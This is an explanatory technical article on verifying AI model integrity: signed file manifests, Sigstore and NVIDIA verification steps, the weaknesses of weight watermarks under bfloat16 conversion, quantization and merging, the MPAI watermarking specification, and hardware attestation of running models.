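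### A signed list of files

A large model is stored as a folder of files. At two bytes per weight, the 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 GB, usually split across several files. The folder also contains settings and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the network reads. If Eve edits the tokenizer, the model can behave differently without any change to its weights. A hidden mark would reveal this only if Alice had included a hash of the tokenizer in the message, as in the test with swapped class names.

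Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. Alice's program works as follows:

1. It hashes every file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with Alice's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature together in one small file.

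In symbols, with H for the hash function:

manifest = (name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

Engineers call this a detached signature because it leaves the model's files unchanged. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signature file can be stored alongside the rest of the model.

If Alice signed each file separately, Eve could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over the complete list of files, partly to prevent such mismatches. Hashing the files individually is still useful because a computer can hash several at once and, if a vendor offers the same weights in different formats, Bob can check only the files he uses.

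### Checking Llama 3.1 70B

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the steps for a 16-bit version of this model from the NGC Catalog, the company's model hub:

1. Bob looks up which version his software uses. In the example, its tag is `bf16-tool-calling-fix`.
2. He downloads the model files for that version.
3. He downloads the signature, a separate file called `result.sigstore`.
4. He downloads NVIDIA's public certificate, which contains the public key.
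5. He runs the command `model_signing verify` on the folder. The program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the results with the list.

Any difference produces an error. The table shows what Bob's program would find after various kinds of tampering.

| What Eve does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Flips one bit in a weight file | The file's hash differs from the one in the manifest |
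| Changes a weight file and its hash in the manifest | The signature doesn't match the manifest |
| Adds a file to the folder | A file that isn't in the manifest |
| Changes the model and signs it with her own key | A signature from the wrong signer |
| Substitutes an older release with its signature | Nothing wrong, unless Bob also checks the version |

In NVIDIA's example, the model, the signature and the certificate all come from NVIDIA's servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace all three. Bob would be safer if he got the certificate once, from a source he trusted, and kept his own copy for later checks.

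CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. A file hash has an advantage here because a program can compute it from the file's bytes without loading the model. Bob has to load the weights before he can read a hidden mark, and some model files, such as those in Python's pickle format, can run code when loaded. CoSAI mentions that an organisation might ban pickle outright.

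### Who signs, and with which key

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which describes the company as the first major model hub to do so. Soule and Bergmann report in *IBM Granite 4.0* that IBM signs every released version of its Granite 4 language models and ships each with a file called `model.sig`.

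Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can use it to sign altered models. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids this risk with certificates that expire soon after use. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. After an author uploads a model in the usual way, Kaggle vouches for the author's identity, obtains a short-lived certificate, signs the model and stores the signature with it. Sigstore records the signing in a public log. An attacker who took over the author's account could still sign a model, but the author could find the entry in the log.

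OpenSSF calls the Kaggle system integrated in one passage and a prototype in another, so it is unclear how many authors can use it. The design also weakens one of the main benefits of signing. CoSAI claims that signatures completely eliminate the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is reasonable if the author signs the model before uploading it and the user verifies the author's signature. If the hub both confirms the author's identity and makes the signature, a compromised hub could sign an altered model in the author's name.

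Suppose Eve downloads one of Alice's open models, plants a backdoor and uploads the result to a public hub under a name that resembles Alice's. If Eve copied Alice's signature file, the hashes wouldn't match. If she signed the model herself, the signature would be valid, so Bob would also need to check the signer's name. For this reason, the Sigstore version of the verification command takes the expected identity as an input. If Eve left out the signature, Bob would be suspicious only if he knew that Alice signed all her models.

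A hidden mark wouldn't help the public here, because Alice can't publish the embedding key without letting Eve write marks too.

Signatures don't protect against tampering that happens before signing. Google (2025) says that signing during training and checking the signature before every use lets users trust the model, provided that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. CoSAI wants vendors to sign as early as possible, and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. It cites the SolarWinds attack, which came through a software supplier, as an example of malicious software with a valid signature.

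CoSAI also goes too far when it says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence, because a valid signature on a faulty model is good evidence that the producer released it in that state.

### The case for hiding the signature in the weights

Abuadbba and colleagues give two arguments for embedding besides the risk of losing a separate signature. Protecting signatures may require additional infrastructure, such as certificate authorities, which confirm who owns a public key. A vendor with many models also has to store a separate signature for each, together with records of how it trained them.

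A lost signature file is easy to replace, and NVIDIA's software has a separate command for downloading one. Eve can delete a signature file as easily as she can destroy a hidden mark, and Bob will notice that either is missing only if he knows to expect it.

A more serious objection to file signatures is that confirming the public keys of thousands of vendors takes effort. But embedding keys must be delivered securely too. Maruseac and colleagues designed the OMS format to work with company certificates, plain keys or Sigstore, so a small vendor doesn't need to set up its own certificate authority.

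Signed manifests can also carry information about a model. CoSAI describes signed statements about the training data, the process that produced the model and its score on a particular test. The OMS introduction lists such fields as optional, with fuller support to come. Both customers and auditors can use these statements because reading them doesn't require a secret.

CoSAI considered placing the signature inside the model file but rejected the idea because every file format would need its own version. DeepiSign-G avoids this problem by hiding the mark in the weights. If someone moves the same 32-bit weights from a pickle file to another format, the mark survives, provided Bob's program reads the weights in the same order, whereas a hash of the original file would no longer match. This is an advantage of embedding, although Alice could get the same benefit by hashing and signing the weight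 values in a fixed order instead of the file. Conversions that change the values are a bigger problem for the mark.

### How conversion to bfloat16 erases the mark

The bfloat16 format has only seven fraction bits. For weights between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.016 to 0.031), neighbouring bfloat16 values are

2⁻⁶ × 2⁻⁷ = 2⁻¹³ ≈ 0.00012

apart. That is almost 7,000 times as much as one hidden bit can move a weight in a full DeepiSign-G block with d = 7, which is about 0.000000018. Suppose Alice hides a bit and a weight moves from 0.02 to 0.020000018. The nearest bfloat16 value is about 0.0200195 in both cases, so the difference disappears when Bob converts the model.

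This comparison isn't quite conclusive, because each hidden bit affects 2,048 weights and some trace of it could survive in their sum even if most of the individual changes vanish. The error in the coefficients is more conclusive. If rounding errors are spread evenly over the gap between neighbouring values, their typical size is the gap divided by √12. The transform preserves the sum of squares, so the typical error is the same in a coefficient as in a weight. The table gives the results for weights near 0.003, a typical size in a block with d = 7.

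| Number format | Gap between neighbouring values near 0.003 | Typical error in a coefficient, in units of 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000000023 | 0.0007 |
| 16-bit half precision | 0.0000019 | 5.5 |
| bfloat16 | 0.000015 | 44 |

An error of around 44 units makes the lowest four binary digits random, so Bob would find a bit error rate of about 50%, as he would after retraining. Converting the model back to 32 bits wouldn't restore the lost digits.

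Alice could hide the mark in coarser digits. To survive bfloat16 rounding reliably, one unit would need to be about 0.00005, or 500 times larger than before. But Bob would then miss any change of less than about 0.0011 to a single weight, and 0.0011 is more than a third of a typical weight in the block. The mark would tolerate conversion but miss small edits, much like the semi-fragile marks that others have tried.

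A file hash also fails after conversion, because nearly every byte of the weight files changes. The fix is simpler, though, because Alice can convert the model herself, hash the new files and sign them without designing a mark for each number format. The Llama model in NVIDIA's example is a bfloat16 version with its own signature.

### Quantization, merging and adapters

Quantization is usually coarser than conversion to bfloat16. A simple 8-bit method divides the range of the weights into 255 equal steps. If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, each step is about 0.0008, more than six times the gap between bfloat16 values near 0.02. With four bits there are only 15 steps, each about 0.013 wide. Both methods erase all the digits in which DeepiSign-G hides its mark, and both change the file's hash.

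Merging combines the weights of several models, often ones that people have fine-tuned from the same original. In the simplest case, the merged model is an average:

w = ½(w_A + w_B)

Merging two models by averaging their weights also averages their transform coefficients. Suppose Alice fine-tunes a model for two customers and marks both versions with the same key and message. One coefficient must hold a 1 in its lowest binary digit, so it is odd in both versions, say 901 and 1,343. In the merged model it is 1,122, which is even, so Bob reads a 0. Merging two validly marked models can therefore produce an invalid mark, even when both hide the same message. The merged file's hash also matches neither original's.

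Hashes of the original files don't detect an added adapter, so Bob has to check the whole folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies OMS to packages of files for AI agents. Its strict verification should fail if someone adds an unsigned file after signing. The same rule would detect an adapter added to a model's folder, but not one that Bob's software loads from somewhere else.

| What happens to the model | DeepiSign-G mark | Signed file hashes |
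|---|---|---|
| Bob loses the signature file | Still readable with the key | He needs another copy of the signature |
| Someone repackages the same 32-bit weights | Survives | Don't match |
| Someone flips the lowest bit of one weight | Misses the change | Don't match |
| Conversion to bfloat16 or quantization | Erased | Don't match |
| Merging with a different model | Erased | Don't match |
| Someone adds an adapter as a separate file | Survives in the original weights | Original files match, but a strict check finds the extra file |

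CoSAI handles legitimate changes to a model with a new signature at each stage. Whoever fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model signs the result and records which signed model it came from. Bob can then see who is responsible for each version, but he has to trust all of them. A signature on a quantized model, for example, shows who published it but doesn't prove that they quantized the original correctly.

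### The MPAI watermarking specification

MPAI, a standards group for AI-based data coding, published a 2026 specification called *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*. It defines algorithmic integrity as getting the same identifying data from a modified network as from an unmodified one. A network can pass this test after someone has changed most of its weights, so the test is of little use for detecting tampering.

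The specification evaluates three methods of tracing a network. The first either reads or marks weights at secret positions and compares them with a stored record. The second trains a mark into a layer's weights, and the third trains the network to give prearranged labels to a set of secret images. MPAI assesses how much each method affects the network's performance, how well the identifying data survive modification and how much computation it needs.

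The results show how different this aim is from tamper detection. MPAI reduced the weights of the image classifier VGG16 to two bits each, which ruined its classifications, but the mark embedded in a layer during training still had a bit error rate of 0%. The mark also survived ten further epochs of training and the removal of 90% of the weights.

The position-based method could be closer to an integrity check if Bob required the selected weights to match exactly, but MPAI accepts a statistically significant correlation. In the robustness tests the method covers only 512 weights, so even an exact comparison would miss changes to any others. The specification contains no fragile mark and explicitly excludes cryptographic tools.

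### Attesting the model that is running

Hardware attestation is meant to give Bob evidence of which model a remote service has loaded, which file signatures can't provide. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area in which a processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result. Bob can verify the signature through a chain of certificates leading back to the chip's manufacturer. Since large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), he needs evidence from both the GPU and the main processor.

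These reports don't necessarily cover the weights. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a check of the GPU's firmware. For a service run by the AI company Cohere, the main-processor measurements include firmware, the operating system kernel, a read-only file system and the rules for which programs may run. Bob learns that the machine started with approved software, but that software could later load a different model.

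Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI services, addresses this gap by including the expected fingerprint of the weights in the measured software:

1. Tinfoil divides the stored weights into blocks and builds a hash tree over them, which gives a single hash at the top.
2. It writes this top hash into a configuration file.
3. The machine's start-up command includes a hash of the configuration file, so the hardware measures it at launch.
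4. The kernel checks the weights against the tree each time it reads them from disk, and Tinfoil's software rejects any that don't match.

The hardware confirms that the machine started with a particular top hash and with software that enforces it, but it never measures the weights directly. Bob still needs a reason to trust that hash. If the weights are public, he can compare it with the hash from someone who built the same tree, but if they are secret, he may learn only that the provider is using the same model as last week.

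A more direct design appears in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). The protected program hashes the weights once at startup, including those of an adapter, and signs the result:

model evidence = Sign(hardware key, H(weights), nonce)

The nonce is a number used only once, which stops a provider from passing off old evidence as new. Another signature links each answer to the question and to the evidence about the model. This would work even against a provider that recognises test questions, because every answer would come with evidence of which model produced it.

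Attestation can also show that a quantized model was made from a particular original. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the original model goes into the protected environment, which quantizes it, computes the hashes of both versions and signs the two hashes together. If Bob already trusts the original's hash, he can accept the new one without trusting whoever ran the conversion. The same system can sign the result of a safety test together with the hash of the tested model. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a similar approach for fine-tuning, quantization and chat sessions, with a prototype on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

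The slowdown seems acceptable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU adds under 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Trust in the hardware is a bigger concern. The same survey explains that designers built these environments to resist software attacks, such as a compromised operating system, rather than attackers with physical access to the machine. A hash computed at startup also cannot detect bits that flip in memory later, so protection against Rowhammer depends on how well the hardware guards its memory.

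According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), attestation moves the customer's trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, ties the service to particular GPUs, and leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative that lets a provider prove it ran a calculation correctly, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in the hardware. But with FlashProve, an earlier system, making the proof takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary installation takes to process the prompt. Such systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic. If an honest provider runs the model in bfloat16, its answers can differ from that version's on long texts, and it then can't produce a proof.
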